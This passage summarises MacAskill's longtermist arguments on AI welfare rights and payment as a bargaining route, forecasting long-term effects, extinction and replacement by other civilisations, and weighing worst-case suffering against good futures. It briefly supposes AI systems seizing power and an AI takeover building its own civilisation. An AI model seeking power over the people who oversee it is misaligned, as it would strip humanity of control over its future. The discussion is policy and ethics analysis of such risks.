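AI rights are more useful for the bargaining route. Unlike the chickens, an AI system that owned its labour would have something to trade. MacAskill suggests giving AI systems welfare rights and paying them for their work, which would also give them less reason to seize power. But a country that did this alone would raise its costs and put itself at a disadvantage, so he thinks the policy would probably need an international agreement, which would be very hard to verify.

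MacAskill says nobody has examined these ideas in depth, and he expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful. Some of them conflict. For example, removing regulations would help democracies stay ahead of autocracies, while adding safety tests would slow AI down everywhere.

### When we can't predict the effects

We may be unable to foresee what a treaty clause or a moral campaign will do in a million years, but Wiblin, in *Making sense of long-term indirect effects*, thinks the difficulty of forecasting is no excuse for ignoring long-term effects. He agrees that things which seem bad at first can turn out well, but thinks an action probably isn't very valuable if we can't say whether it is more likely to help than to harm.

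The sceptic could instead try to keep humanity alive and leave the rest to later generations. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that this also requires judgements about the far future. If humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, and if none did, he thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. A sceptic who can't tell good civilisations from bad ones should expect such replacements to be as good as ours. If there were a 75% chance of one taking our place, preventing extinction would be worth only a quarter as much as it would be if there were no chance of replacement.

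The problem is worse for anyone who wants to prevent an AI takeover, since the AI systems would probably build a growing civilisation. Most people think that civilisation would be worse than a human one. But anyone willing to make that judgement can't easily refuse to judge whether an autocracy would be worse than a democracy.

Reducing the worst outcomes is a better choice for a sceptic, because people can agree that mass suffering is terrible without agreeing on what would be best. On this view, preventing threats would be among the most urgent tasks. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future with as much suffering as a best feasible future has happiness, and suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. Removing that chance is worth about 0.1, while MacAskill values the whole future at 0.08 when he leaves such outcomes aside. If the chance is only 0.01%, removing it is worth about 0.001.

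MacAskill gives bad things 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones. He still currently suspects that improving good futures is the higher priority, though he is far from certain. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create terrible things. He also notes that many people who set out to prevent extreme suffering have concluded that they don't know how.

Better forecasts would help settle such disputes. On MacAskill's illustrative figures, making surviving futures ideal would do 36 times as much good as removing all risk to survival. But if humanity has a 99% chance of survival and a surviving future is worth only 1% of its potential, the ratio would be almost 10,000 to 1. MacAskill concludes that better estimates of these numbers would be valuable. Nobody can check the numbers directly, but researchers could test some of the assumptions behind them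 within a few years. They could track what fraction people give away after their wealth suddenly grows a thousandfold, or ask people with opposing moral views to reflect for a year with the same AI advisers and measure whether their views converge.
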